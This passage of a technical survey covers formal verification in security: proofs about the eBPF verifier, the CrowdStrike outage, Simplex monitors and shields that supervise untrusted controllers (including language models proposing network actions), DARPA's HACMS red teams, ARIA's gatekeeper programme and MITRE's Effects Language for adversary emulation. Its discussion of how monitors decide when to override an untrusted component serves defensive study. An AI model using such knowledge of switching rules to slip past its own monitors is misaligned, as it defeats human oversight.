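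Their replacement, Keel, comes with a proof in Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the condition has no solution. The proof also covers the checker's memory use and running time. On 1,891 certificates, Keel accepted all those that the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid ones that it had rejected, and ran 1.3 times as fast. Users still have to trust the C compiler, the program that prints Keel as C code, and the part of the verifier that writes the condition. If that condition leaves out a danger, Keel could accept a valid certificate for an unsafe program.

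### Proofs about the verifier

A bug in the Linux verifier can have the same result as a forged proof. If the verifier records too narrow a range for a register, a program can use that register to read or change kernel memory, and an attacker who can load programs may take over the machine. Gershuni and colleagues noted in 2019 that people had recently found several such bugs.

*Agni*, a tool that Vishwanathan and Shachnai (2023), in *Verifying the Verifier*, introduced, checks the part of the verifier that tracks numbers. For every arithmetic or comparison instruction, it tests this condition:

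```
for every value x that fits the verifier's record before the instruction,
    the real result for x fits the record after the instruction
```

A verifier can record the wrong range for a register when arithmetic overflows. Suppose registers have only four bits, so they hold the numbers 0 to 15 and wrap around to 0 after 15. If x is between 10 and 14, then x + 4 gives 14, 15, 0, 1 or 2. A verifier that recorded the result as "14 or 15" would be wrong for x = 12, where the real result is 0.

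Agni translates the verifier's C code into a formula and uses the solver Z3 to search for such an x. When Agni finds a failure, it tries to build an eBPF program that demonstrates the failure. Kernel developers have used Agni's results to repair the verifier.

The method nearly became unusable as the verifier grew. According to the *Agni* slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, a run took 2.5 hours for Linux 4.14, 36 hours for Linux 6.3 and several weeks for Linux 6.4, and runs for the next four versions never finished. A new modular mode cut most runs to minutes, according to a talk summary from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024). Agni's developers could then check new kernel versions regularly, which matters because the verifier changes in every release. By 2026 they had proved the arithmetic and jump operations sound up to a test release of Linux 7.1.

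Other work has improved individual operations. Linux 6.18 includes a new method for multiplying tristate numbers, which *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (2026) describes along with a machine-checked proof. (Rocq is the new name of the proof assistant Coq.)

A gap in Agni's condition contributed to a different kind of failure. The condition covers only values that fit the verifier's record, and there are no such values on a path that can never run, so the condition is true there whatever the verifier does.

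Vishwanathan and colleagues show what went wrong on such paths. Suppose r1 can only be 15, and the verifier has recorded its bits exactly but its range as 0 to 15. The program then tests whether r1 is at most 10, which it cannot be. Older versions of the verifier checked only the range, so they followed the "yes" path and narrowed the range to 0 to 10. The bits still implied that r1 was at least 15, so the next step raised the range's minimum to 15, above its maximum of 10.

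That range contains no numbers, which proves the path can't run. But the verifier couldn't represent an empty range, so it reset the record to "any value" and continued. It could then reject the whole program over an error on that path.

Errors of this type affected Linux for over three years, and one of them caused an outage. When machines in a Kubernetes cluster restarted, the verifier rejected valid Cilium programs, and the whole cluster lost its network connection. No unsafe program got into any kernel. Rejecting every program that the verifier can't prove safe protects the kernel, but it can also prevent defensive software from starting.

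To fix this, Vishwanathan and colleagues added a fast test for whether any number fits both the ranges and the bits. If none does, the verifier drops the path. On 5,563 test configurations, including Cilium's, the changed verifier reached the same verdicts as the old one and took 1.48% longer. It also accepted five safe programs, written for the purpose, that the old one rejected. Linux has adopted the central operation, which finds the next number that matches a given pattern of bits. The researchers proved this operation correct with both Z3 and Lean.

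Each of these proofs covers only part of the system. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) found no comprehensive formal study of the whole verifier, and none of the later work provides one. Safety also depends on code outside the verifier. A slide deck from the Linux Plumbers Conference lists helper functions and the compiler that turns eBPF into machine code among the things that can cause vulnerabilities even when a program passes the verifier. The verifier checks that a program calls a helper with valid arguments, but it doesn't check the helper's own code.

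PREVAIL has had bugs too. Halo Security lists a vulnerability in which it ignored certain writes to memory. *Mitigating Bugs in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Gerhorst, 2025) proposes putting PREVAIL or a restricted Rust compiler in front of the Linux verifier, so that an attacker would need a program that gets past both. This seems worthwhile where security matters most, but more safe programs would be rejected, since they would also have to pass both checks.

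### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's Falcon product runs a program called a sensor on each protected machine. On Windows, part of the sensor is a kernel driver. The company regularly sends the sensor *Rapid Response Content*, which consists of patterns that an interpreter in the sensor compares with events on the machine. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) stresses that this content is configuration data, not code.

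CrowdStrike writes its rules in a language far more restricted than eBPF. A rule can only give patterns for fields that CrowdStrike has defined in a template. It can't jump, loop or name a memory address. These restrictions didn't prevent the 2024 crash, because the fault was in the program that interpreted the rules.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows mechanism through which programs exchange data. Parts of the system disagreed about how many fields it had:

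| Part | Its job | Number of fields |
|---|---|---|
| Template definitions file | lists the fields that rules may use | 21 |
| Content Validator | checks new rules against the definitions file | 21 |
| Sensor code | collects the values from the machine | 20 |
| Content Interpreter | compares the values with the rule's patterns | 20, with no check on which field a rule asks for |

For months the mismatch had no effect, because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the interpreter never needed the missing value. The automated tests did not expose the mismatch because all 12 of CrowdStrike's fixed test cases used a wildcard in that field. A stress test of the template also passed.

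On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules for this template, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The validator approved them because the definitions file listed that field. At the next named-pipe event, the interpreter looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses, so it read whatever lay past the end of the list and treated it as an address. This value passed the code's check for a zero address but pointed to invalid memory, and Windows crashed when the driver tried to read from there.

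The validator's check was reasonable, but its environment model was wrong. It compared the rules with a description of the sensor that nobody had checked against the sensor's code. Random testing like Cedar's would probably have exposed the mismatch quickly by putting a real pattern in field 21 and crashing a test machine.

Microsoft's certification didn't prevent the outage either. CrowdStrike runs Microsoft's driver tests on each new version of the Windows sensor, using the latest content available at the time. Later content can make the same driver behave in ways the tests didn't cover, just as a change to an inner playbook can invalidate the review of the outer one.

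By 29 July about 99% of Windows sensors were online again, compared with the week before the update. CrowdStrike's repairs came at several points between writing the sensor and running a rule:

| Change | What it would have done in this case |
|---|---|
| The build tool counts the inputs when compiling the sensor (in use from 27 July 2024) | exposed the mismatch before the sensor's release in February |
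| The validator rejects rules that use more fields than the sensor supplies (due by 19 August) | stopped the new rule before release |
| Every new rule goes through further test procedures before release | probably crashed a test machine |
| New rules go to a few machines first | limited the number of crashes |
| The interpreter checks the length of the list before reading (added on 25 July) | refused the read and kept Windows running |

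CrowdStrike also corrected the sensor so that it supplies 21 values, gave customers more control over when they receive new content, and hired two outside companies to review the code. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that the outage started a debate about whether Microsoft should let other companies' products into the Windows kernel at all. CrowdStrike said in 2024 that it would move functions out of the kernel as Windows made this possible, but that much work remained before a security product could do without a driver.

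An eBPF-style verifier would have forced CrowdStrike to make the last repair in the table before releasing the driver. If the interpreter had been an eBPF program, its field number would have come from a rule that would not have been available to the verifier. The verifier would have had to allow for any number, including those past the end of the 160-byte list of 20 addresses. It would therefore have rejected the interpreter unless the code checked that the field existed before each read. With that check in place, the same faulty rule could have arrived in July without causing a crash.

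The verifier's protection would be weaker if the mistake were in a helper function. If the kernel described a helper as supplying 21 values when it supplied 20, the verifier would rely on the wrong description, as CrowdStrike's validator did. But kernel developers write the helpers and many programs share them, so there are fewer descriptions to get right and more chances to notice an error.

### Safe for the kernel, wrong for the network

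None of the three properties that the verifier establishes concerns which packets a filter should drop. In the filter for the domain controller, suppose a developer accidentally swaps DROP and PASS:

```
6   r0 = PASS
7   if r5 == W1 goto 9
8   r0 = DROP
9   exit
```

The verifier's line-by-line check is the same as before, because both decisions are valid values for r0, so it accepts the program. The domain controller then ignores every machine except w1, the infected workstation, and nobody can log in from any other machine.

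The original version has a subtler fault in that it never checks whether a packet uses IPv4. In an IPv6 packet, bytes 26 to 29 are part of a longer sender address, so they are unlikely to match w1's IPv4 address. Malware on w1 can therefore get past the filter by using IPv6, if the network allows it. The verifier can't detect this fault, because the packet does have a byte 29 and reading it is safe.

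A proof could catch both faults, and for a program with three paths it would be easy. The property to prove would be "the program returns DROP exactly when w1 sent the packet". A solver would return a counterexample for each version, an ordinary packet from w2 for the swapped one and an IPv6 packet from w1 for the original. But only the owner of this network can specify that property, because it depends on whose packets they want to drop. The kernel's developers could write the memory rule once for everybody because every eBPF program should stay within its memory.

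CrowdStrike faces the same problem with its rules. A pattern that reads no invalid memory can still match a harmless program and lead the sensor to block it on every customer's machines. Of the repairs in the table, releasing rules to a few machines first helps most with this, and CrowdStrike lists a sudden rise in false alarms among the problems it is meant to reveal. It works only if the first machines resemble the rest. The owner of the four-host network could try the swapped filter on w2 and w3 first, but if nobody logs in through those machines, the mistake may go unnoticed until the filter reaches the domain controller.

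## Verified controllers that supervise an untrusted one

The eBPF verifier can follow every path through a program because the programs are short and their language is small. Following every path is infeasible for a language model that picks response actions or a controller that learned its behaviour from data. The *Simplex architecture* instead lets the unverified component act only while a simpler, verified one could still take over and keep the system safe.

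The Simplex architecture combines a complex controller, which does the work and doesn't have to be verified, with a simple, verified backup controller and a monitor. The monitor checks the complex controller's next command against the current state, and switches to the backup if the command could lead to a state from which the backup couldn't recover. The monitor can also switch back once the system is safe and stable again, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes.

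Engineers first used the Simplex design to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they were running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw (2008) treats Simplex as a general way of combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

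### Using a component without trusting it

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has verified Bubble Sort, which is slow, and also has a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any item. When the fast program finishes, the component checks in one pass that the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if a person does the fast program's sorting.

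People can be untrusted controllers in other systems too. After major surgery, some patients can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to stay safe however often they press it.

It is easy to check that a list is sorted, but there may be no way to check that a steering command is the right one. The monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command. It rejects the command if the controller might not be able to recover, and otherwise allows it, even though it may not be the right one.

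Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is sophisticated and specific to that aircraft. The backup uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle. Because trust in the backup comes from long experience, the 777 is a better example of the architecture than of verification.

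The design works only if faults in the complex controller cannot corrupt the monitor or the simple controller. The simple controller must also always run in time and work correctly despite every fault the designers assumed possible.

### Braking in front of a wall

A warehouse robot drives towards a wall at speed v, and its brakes slow it at a rate of at least b. Once it starts braking, it needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. But the monitor runs only once per control cycle. If a cycle lasts at most ε seconds, the robot can travel another εv before the next check. The monitor may therefore let it hold its speed for one more cycle only if

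```
distance to the wall  >  v²/(2b) + εv
```

With v = 2 m/s, b = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.25 s, the robot needs 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 metres to stop. Suppose the complex controller is faulty and never brakes.

| Time | Distance left | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.2 m | more than 2.5 m, so the robot keeps going |
| 0.25 s | 2.7 m | more than 2.5 m, so the robot keeps going |
| 0.5 s | 2.2 m | less than 2.5 m, so the simple controller brakes |
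| 2.5 s | 0.2 m | the robot has stopped |

The proof is by induction, like the one for the guard on the four-host network. If a check passes, the robot will still have at least its braking distance, v²/(2b), left at the next check, so the brakes can stop it in time.

If the designer forgot the εv term, the limit would be 2 metres. The check at 2.2 metres would pass, and the next check would come at 1.7 metres. The robot needs 2 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 0.8 m/s.

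The limit also depends on the command. *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014) uses a longer formula for robots that may accelerate at up to A:

```
v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv)
```

With A = 1 m/s², this comes to about 3.1 metres. The monitor could therefore let the robot speed up for one cycle at 3.2 metres, but at 2.7 metres it could only let the robot hold its speed.

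*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves such limits with symbols in place of numbers, so they hold for every robot that fits the model. It also defines safety around moving obstacles. *Passive safety* means the robot never collides while driving, although something may still run into it once it has stopped. A stricter version also requires the robot to stop where a moving obstacle has enough room to brake, given the obstacle's speed, brakes and reaction time.

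All these proofs assume that the robot can brake at rate b. If the floor is wet and the robot can slow down at only 0.5 m/s², it needs 4 metres to stop. The monitor would still not brake until the robot was 2.2 metres from the wall, and the robot would hit the wall at about 1.3 m/s.

Few systems have such a convenient formula. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) stresses that Simplex works only if its switching rule is safe without being too cautious, and that the rule is limited by how well its designers can describe the states from which the simple controller can recover.

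### From a proved model to machine code

A monitor written by hand could contain the εv mistake. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) instead derives the monitor from the safety proof. It starts with a model in *differential dynamic logic*, a language that combines a controller's decisions with equations for how the physical world responds. The theorem prover KeYmaera X proves the model safe, and ModelPlex then computes the conditions a real run must meet for that proof to apply to it.

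Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, use a small robot as an example. The model looks like this in words, where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle and V is the top speed:

```
repeat:
    either   if d ≥ εV, choose any speed v from 0 to V
    or       set v to 0
    then     drive at speed v for at most ε seconds
```

The model treats stopping as instantaneous because the robot is so slow, so it has no braking-distance term, v²/(2b). It also doesn't specify how to choose the speed, so the proof covers every controller that follows the rule, including one that nobody has examined. ModelPlex derives two monitors, shown here without some bookkeeping conditions. The plus sign marks a newly proposed or newly measured value, and t is the time since the last decision.

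```
control monitor:   (d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  or  v⁺ = 0
plant monitor:     0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε  and  d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t⁺)
```

The control monitor checks the untrusted controller's decision before it reaches the motors. If the decision fails the check, the system discards it and stops the robot, a response that has been proved safe. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains that this works because the fallback can recover from a bad decision as long as it has had no permanent physical effect.

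The plant monitor checks whether the world is behaving as the model predicts ("plant" is the engineers' word for the physical system under control). It requires only enough remaining distance for the proof to hold, because real sensors would almost never report the exact predicted distance. If this check fails, something the proof ruled out has already happened; for example, an obstacle may have moved. The system raises an alarm and the robot can still brake, but there is no proof that braking will be enough. Mitsch and Platzer explain that a guarantee in such cases needs a limit on how far reality can depart from the model.

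The monitors can't run on a computer as they stand because they use real numbers with unlimited precision (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). VeriPhy replaces each number with an interval of 32-bit integers guaranteed to contain it. If the interval for the distance is 5.4 to 5.6 cm and the limit is 5.5 cm, the comparison has no definite answer, so the robot stops. A compiler that has been proved correct then turns the result into machine code.

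The trusted base is still large. It includes the cores of two proof assistants (about 12,000 lines in total), a parser, an arithmetic solver, and the drivers for the sensors and motors. Users also have to trust that the untrusted controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the code on a cheap robot with a top speed of 25 cm/s and a control cycle of about 200 milliseconds. They designed one controller to speed up near an obstacle. The monitor intervened about 4.6 cm away, and the robot stopped with about 2.6 cm to spare. The proof assumed perfect sensor readings, but the distance sensor could be off by 3 cm, so the researchers added a safety margin of about 3 cm. In simulation, the monitors also detected obstacles that moved maliciously. According to the paper's text, emergency braking then kept the robot safe, but a caption mentions collisions caused by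 the environment, so the outcome is unclear.

### Red teams against a verified helicopter

The assumption about memory is critical in cyber defence because an attacker may control the complex component. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* gives the agency's account.

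HACMS began with a hobbyist's quadcopter, whose software was so interconnected that an attacker who broke into one part gained access to everything. Researchers used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, and divided the code on the mission computer into partitions. The red team then failed to break in, as did hackers at a public challenge at the DEF CON security conference.

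The researchers next applied the approach to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can also carry pilots. Before the changes, the red team had quickly broken into its computer system and taken over the flight-control computer. After the changes, the team made no progress in six weeks. DARPA then gave the team access to the partition that ran the camera, but it couldn't get out of that partition or disrupt anything outside it. The team failed again when the researchers repeated the test in flight with two pilots on board.

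Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, lists seL4 among the verified components that held up in these tests. seL4 is a very small kernel that keeps programs in separate partitions and has a machine-checked proof.

This is good evidence that isolation can survive determined attackers, especially because they started from inside. But the account comes from DARPA, which ran the programme, and it doesn't describe the red team's size or methods. DARPA's claim that such proofs imply nobody can hack the software is too strong, because a proof covers only the stated properties. The red team also kept control of the camera partition, and isolation wouldn't have stopped it from sending false pictures to any component that relied on the camera.

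DARPA also used verified parsers, and estimates that about 80% of publicly listed software vulnerabilities involve parsing. That is a reason to worry about Cedar's parser, which Cedar's formal model does not cover.

A company can't repeat HACMS across its whole network, because it can't rewrite the software it buys from hundreds of suppliers. It could run a much smaller component on a verified foundation like the one in HACMS, such as the monitor that decides which hosts a response agent may isolate. HACMS doesn't show how to write that monitor's rules.

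### Shields for learning agents

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes Simplex from a *shield*. Simplex replaces the complex controller when there is danger, while a shield leaves it in control but rejects or changes individual actions. Shields suit reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and learns from rewards, because they let the agent explore without doing anything disastrous.

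*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields automatically from rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "eventually". The algorithm needs the rules and a simplified model of the environment, but no knowledge of how the agent learns. In most of the experiments, the shielded agents also learned better than the unshielded ones. The main drawback is that somebody has to model, at least roughly, which actions are unsafe in which situations. According to the paper, this is unavoidable whenever an action's safety depends on the state of the environment.

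The construction models the problem as a game against the environment. It starts from the states where the rules are already broken and works backwards to find every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield then blocks every action that leads to any of these states.

Jie Fu and colleagues have also used this method to synthesise complete network defence strategies from temporal-logic goals. A small version for the four-host network shows what the method adds to a simple guard.

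### A defence strategy for the four hosts

Suppose malware can take over the domain controller only from w3, where an administrator has logged in. In each round the defender isolates one host, releases one or waits. Then the attacker infects one workstation that is online or, if w3 is already infected and online, takes over the domain controller. The defender's goal is

```
always (dc is clean and online, and at most two hosts are isolated)
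```

At the start of the defender's turn, all that matters is which workstations are isolated (seven possibilities) and whether w3 is infected, so there are 14 situations to consider.

In one of them the defender has already lost. If w1 and w2 are isolated and w3 is infected, isolating w3 would break the limit of two, and any other action leaves w3 online for the attacker to use. Working backwards from there gives two prohibitions:

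- Never end a turn with w3 infected and online.
- Never end a turn with w1 and w2 both isolated, because the attacker can then infect w3.

In each of the other 13 situations, the defender has at least one action that respects both prohibitions, so together they form the shield.

The guard from the original four-host example is less strict than the shield. If w1 is isolated, the guard would let the defender isolate w2 as well, but the shield blocks this. As with the robot at 2.2 metres, nothing has gone wrong yet, but one more step would make recovery impossible. The drawback is that if w1 and w2 both carry ransomware, one of them has to stay online.

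The method can also show that a goal is impossible. If the owner adds a requirement that w3 always come back online eventually, no strategy can achieve the new goal, because releasing w3 after it has been infected and isolated would give the attacker the domain controller. Adding an action that reinstalls an isolated host makes the goal achievable, though the attacker may infect w3 again each time it returns.

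Larger networks quickly become difficult. If each host can be online or isolated, and clean or infected, there are 4ⁿ situations for n hosts, which is about a million for ten hosts and a trillion for twenty. The example stayed small because it could leave out the infections on w1 and w2, which didn't affect the result. On a real network, someone would have to justify every such simplification.

### How a network differs from a robot

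The robot's braking rate changes slowly, and engineers can measure it. But the assumption that only w3 can reach the domain controller becomes false as soon as the administrator logs in on w1, and no equation predicts when that will happen. A monitor like VeriPhy's plant monitor could watch for such logins and raise an alarm, but the shield would be wrong until somebody updated the model.

Unlike a wet floor, an attacker can also search for weaknesses in a proof, such as a move that the model leaves out. For example, an unknown flaw might make the domain controller vulnerable from w1. An attacker who knows the switching rule can exploit the fallback too. If the simple controller responds to danger by disconnecting machines, a few false signs of infection may be enough to make the defence itself cause an outage.

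Late information does far more damage in the network than in the braking example, where a delay of a quarter of a second made a difference of half a metre. If the defender in the four-host game learns of an infection one round late, the attacker can infect w3 in one round and take over the domain controller in the next, before the defender knows about the infection. With this delay, the defender can guarantee the goal only by never leaving w3 online for two rounds in a row, even when it is healthy. Real alerts can come much later than that, and some infections never cause an alert. Engineers can state the largest error of a distance sensor, but nobody can state the longest time that malware designed to stay hidden will go undetected.

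The hardest problem is that networks often have no safe fallback. In a Simplex system, the simple controller typically halts the machine, which keeps a robot, for example, from driving into anything. On a network, isolating every host would stop malware from spreading but would also shut down the business. Doing nothing avoids that outage but lets the attacker continue, and so does waiting for a human analyst to respond.

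Some of the design still transfers. Passive safety guarantees that a robot won't drive into anything, but doesn't cover other things driving into the robot. The four-host guard enforces a similar guarantee, which covers only harm that the defence itself would cause, so refusing an action is always a valid fallback.

The approach in the sorting example works well for changes that a program can check before they take effect. A language model could propose new forwarding rules for the network, and a NetKAT tool could check that they isolate w1 and keep the other hosts connected. If the check fails, the current rules stay in place. This protects the network from a bad proposal, but w1 remains connected until a proposal passes the check.

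### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is a much larger attempt to make such guarantees practical. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its output.

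Ammann, the programme's director, revised the plan in May 2026 because AI had improved faster than ARIA expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved £18 million meant for fine-tuning models into open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs. The broader aim is now to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

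The change makes sense if the main obstacle is the effort that proofs require. Ammann takes HACMS as evidence that verified software can withstand attack, but notes that the effort of verification has scaled poorly with system size. AI agents could reduce that effort, and nobody would need to trust them because a small checker can examine their proofs. People would then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, which the checker can't judge.

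The programme's cybersecurity work is mainly about verified software, such as kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries. The plan also includes a main controller with a monitor and a certified backup, but for physical systems such as energy and transport. Automated incident response isn't among the examples.

As the plan suggests, a specification could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which would suit this setting well. The system would not need a perfectly safe fallback, since isolating w1 would only have to be less harmful than leaving it online. But somebody would have to estimate what the attacker would have done with w1, which no sensor can measure.

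## Effects Language, which gives attack plans a formal meaning

Red teams often use *adversary emulation*, which means replaying a documented past attack step by step, usually in a test network, to train defenders or to see which steps a security product detects. *AttackMate* (2026) argues that such attacks should be automated, repeatable and flexible. Repeatability matters most when comparing products, because the comparison is unfair if each faces a slightly different attack.

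Analysts usually record attacks as prose or diagrams, which can be ambiguous. In one published diagram of an attack by the MuddyWater group, two branches meet at a single step. The diagram doesn't show whether the attacker needs both branches to succeed or only one, so a reader has to guess, and a program can't interpret it without an added rule.

Damodaran and Rowe (2025), of the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, supply such rules in *Automated Repeatable Adversary Threat Emulation with Effects Language (EL)*. In EL, the diagram is the program, and a formal semantics defines how it runs. Earlier work had also given attack diagrams formal meanings. *Adversarial Formal Semantics of Attack Trees and Related Problems* (2022), for example, defines which sequences of events count as a successful attack, but it is for analysing attacks, whereas EL carries them out. Damodaran and Rowe know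 of no other tool for running attack graphs that has a formal semantics.

### How a plan runs

An EL plan is a directed graph. A typical node has a precondition and an action, which is a script. The precondition may concern the result of an earlier action, the state of the target system, or something external such as the time of day. A separate module monitors these conditions and alerts the engine when one holds. Damodaran and Rowe want the module to check each condition as late as possible, because a defender may have undone an earlier step in the meantime. Miller, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Adversary Emulation*, similarly argue that emulation software has to combine planning with acting, because it starts with incomplete information about the network.

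Each node is inactive, delayed, active or fired. An active node fires when its precondition holds. Its inactive children then become active, after a delay if the planner has set one. A node with several children starts parallel branches. Logic nodes rejoin branches. An AND node (a conjunctive join) waits for all its parents to fire, while an OR node (a disjunctive join) waits for only one. A run begins at one or more entry nodes and ends when any goal node fires.

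A timeout deactivates a node that has waited too long for its precondition. It doesn't stop a script that has already started, and nothing else in the published rules does. Loops have a counter, which the engine checks after each pass, so a counter of 4 gives five passes. A counter of −1 makes the loop repeat until a separate break condition holds.

An effect developer writes the scripts, and a planner draws the graph in an editor that rejects badly formed loops and other structural errors. A tester then tries the scripts and graph together on a representative system. Finally, a red-team operator runs the finished plan, which ideally even a novice could do.

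### A plan with four nodes

Suppose node A writes a harmless marker file on test machine m1, and node B writes one on m2. The AND node J joins A and B, and the goal node G waits for evidence that both files exist.

```
A ──┐
    ├── J (A and B) ── G
B ──┘
```

In each round, the engine collects the new alerts, works out which active nodes can fire, and fires them. In EL diagrams, A and its script appear as one node, but the rules treat the script as a separate child that becomes active when A fires. Neither script here has any further condition.

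| Round | New alert | What fires | Active afterwards | Path total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | A, B | 10 |
| 1 | A's precondition holds | A | B, A's script, J | 8 |
| 2 | B's precondition holds | A's script, B | B's script, J | 3 |
| 3 | none | B's script, J | G | 1 |
| 4 | both files exist | G | none | 0 |

J fires in the same round that B's script starts. It checks only that A and B have fired, meaning that their preconditions held, and not that either file exists. If the planner had left G's precondition empty, the run would have reached its goal in round 4 even if B's script had failed.

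The timing of alerts matters too, because the engine compares each batch of alerts only with the nodes active at that moment. If G waited only for the file on m1, the alert could arrive at the start of round 3, before G was active. The engine would ignore it, and G would wait forever unless the alert came again.

### What Damodaran and Rowe proved

They proved five properties of these rules:

- Every node is always in exactly one of the four states.
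- A plan without infinite loops changes state only finitely many times.
- If no node has a timeout, every path from an entry node to a later node keeps at least one delayed or active node on it until the run reaches that later node.
- If, in addition, every node without parents is an entry node and every precondition eventually holds, every active node can eventually fire.
- A plan that meets all these conditions and has a path from an entry node to a goal node reaches a goal in finite time.

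The proof of the second property gives each state a list of three numbers: the sum of the loop counters, the total length of all paths leading on from delayed and active nodes, and the number of delayed nodes. Every change of state lowers one of these numbers without raising any earlier in the list. Since none can fall below zero, the changes must stop. The last column of the table gives the second number for the four-node plan, measuring each path by its number of nodes. At the start, A and B each have a two-node path to their own script and a three-node path to G, for a total of ten.

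The published pseudocode appears to contain an error that breaks the last property for some plans with loops. When a loop restarts, the engine reactivates its first node. If that node has no delay, the pseudocode sets its expiry time to the current moment, although it should have no expiry time unless the planner gave it a timeout. A later step in the same round removes expired nodes, so the loop stops after one pass and the run hangs. Changing one word would fix the pseudocode, and the real engine, a Rust program, may not have the error. The proofs were done by hand and did not reveal the error, just as the first KATch proof did not reveal an error in KATch's procedure. Damodaran and Rowe describe the pseudocode as a specification for the engine but do not prove that the engine follows it.

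The last property is a liveness property, which guarantees that an attack will reach its goal if every precondition eventually holds. This assumes that no defender ever blocks a step. Damodaran and Rowe acknowledge that real runs can get stuck because a precondition never holds, and they present the proofs as basic checks that the language's own rules don't stop an attack from proceeding. That is useful for a tool that has to repeat attacks reliably, but none of the five properties rules out a harmful action.

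### The record of an attack

When a run finishes, EL produces a *proof of attack*, a chronological record of the nodes that fired. Damodaran and Rowe want this record to include the time of each step, the command, the machines involved and whether the step succeeded. Their example entry contains a time, a command and the output that satisfied the next node's precondition. An evaluator can compare the record with a product's alerts to see which steps the product missed.

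"Proof" here means evidence, and its quality depends on the planner. A script's success appears in the record only if a later precondition checked the result. The record omits logic nodes, so for the four-node plan it would list A, B, their scripts and G. G's entry would be the only evidence that the files exist, and if G's precondition were empty, there would be none. The defender's logs could confirm what happened, but Damodaran and Rowe treat that option as outside the scope of their paper.

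The published procedure also prints the record only after a goal node has fired. If a defender stops the attack halfway, the record never appears, even though the owner would especially need to know what the attack had changed. An engine could avoid this by saving each entry immediately.

### Savings in time and labour

Damodaran and Rowe compared the work with and without EL for one complete scenario, which MITRE had already used to evaluate security products. The scenario imitates Wizard Spider, a Russia-based criminal group. Their table gives the number of months and people for each task, from reviewing intelligence to publishing the report. Multiplying the two gives the task's labour in person-months, if everyone worked on it full-time.

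| | Without EL | With EL |
|---|---|---|
| First run, months | 17 | 15.75 |
| First run, person-months | 66 | 55.25 |
| Repeat run, months | 7 | 2.95 |
| Repeat run, person-months | 28 | 4.95 |

For the first run, they report a 7% saving in both time and labour. The time figure is right, but the labour saving is 16% in person-months. It is 33% if one adds up the people listed for each task, as they seem to do for repeat runs. Automating the scenario took longer with EL, seven months instead of five. Nearly all the saving came from running the attack, which took ten people two months without EL and one person about a week with it.

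The paper doesn't explain how these figures were measured, and they look like rounded estimates. The baseline is a set of steps hard-coded into a control server, so the figures don't show whether EL saves work compared with another automation tool. It seems safe to conclude that repeat runs take much less work, because that is true of most automation, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

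### Running as written and running safely

If the address listed for m2 now belonged to another company, the four-node plan would still run as written. B would fire, its script would write a file on that company's machine, and the proof of attack would accurately record a break-in.

EL has no way to state that a target is forbidden. Its semantics treats each script as a black box that could contain any program, like a shell command in CACAO. A planner can give B a precondition that m2's address is on an approved list, but nothing makes the script use the address that the precondition checked. Petri nets, which partly inspired EL, include the environment in the model, but EL leaves the attacked network outside the formalism. A proof about an EL plan therefore can't establish what happens to the network.

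Effects Language also does not limit the damage a plan can do. Loop counters bound how often a step repeats, but one run of a script could wipe every disk it can reach.

Damodaran and Rowe deliberately leave out clean-up, arguing that a separate restoration process makes the restored system easier to trust. This is sensible for a test network that the owner can reset from a saved copy, but much less sensible for a live one. A planner could add clean-up nodes to the plan, but the run ends as soon as any goal node fires, so clean-up on another branch might never start.

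Adding these features would require an action vocabulary with declared conditions and effects. Automated planning has had such languages for decades. *Bounty Hunter* (2025) describes STRIPS, an early planning system that defines when each action is possible and what it changes. *Symbolic Attack Chain Generation from Atomic Red Team Techniques* (2026) describes PDDL, a planning language that keeps general rules about actions separate from the description of a particular network. An entry for the marker file might look like this:

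```
action     mark(h)
allowed    if h ∈ Scope and used < 2
changes    marked becomes marked ∪ {h},  used becomes used + 1
undo       unmark(h)
```

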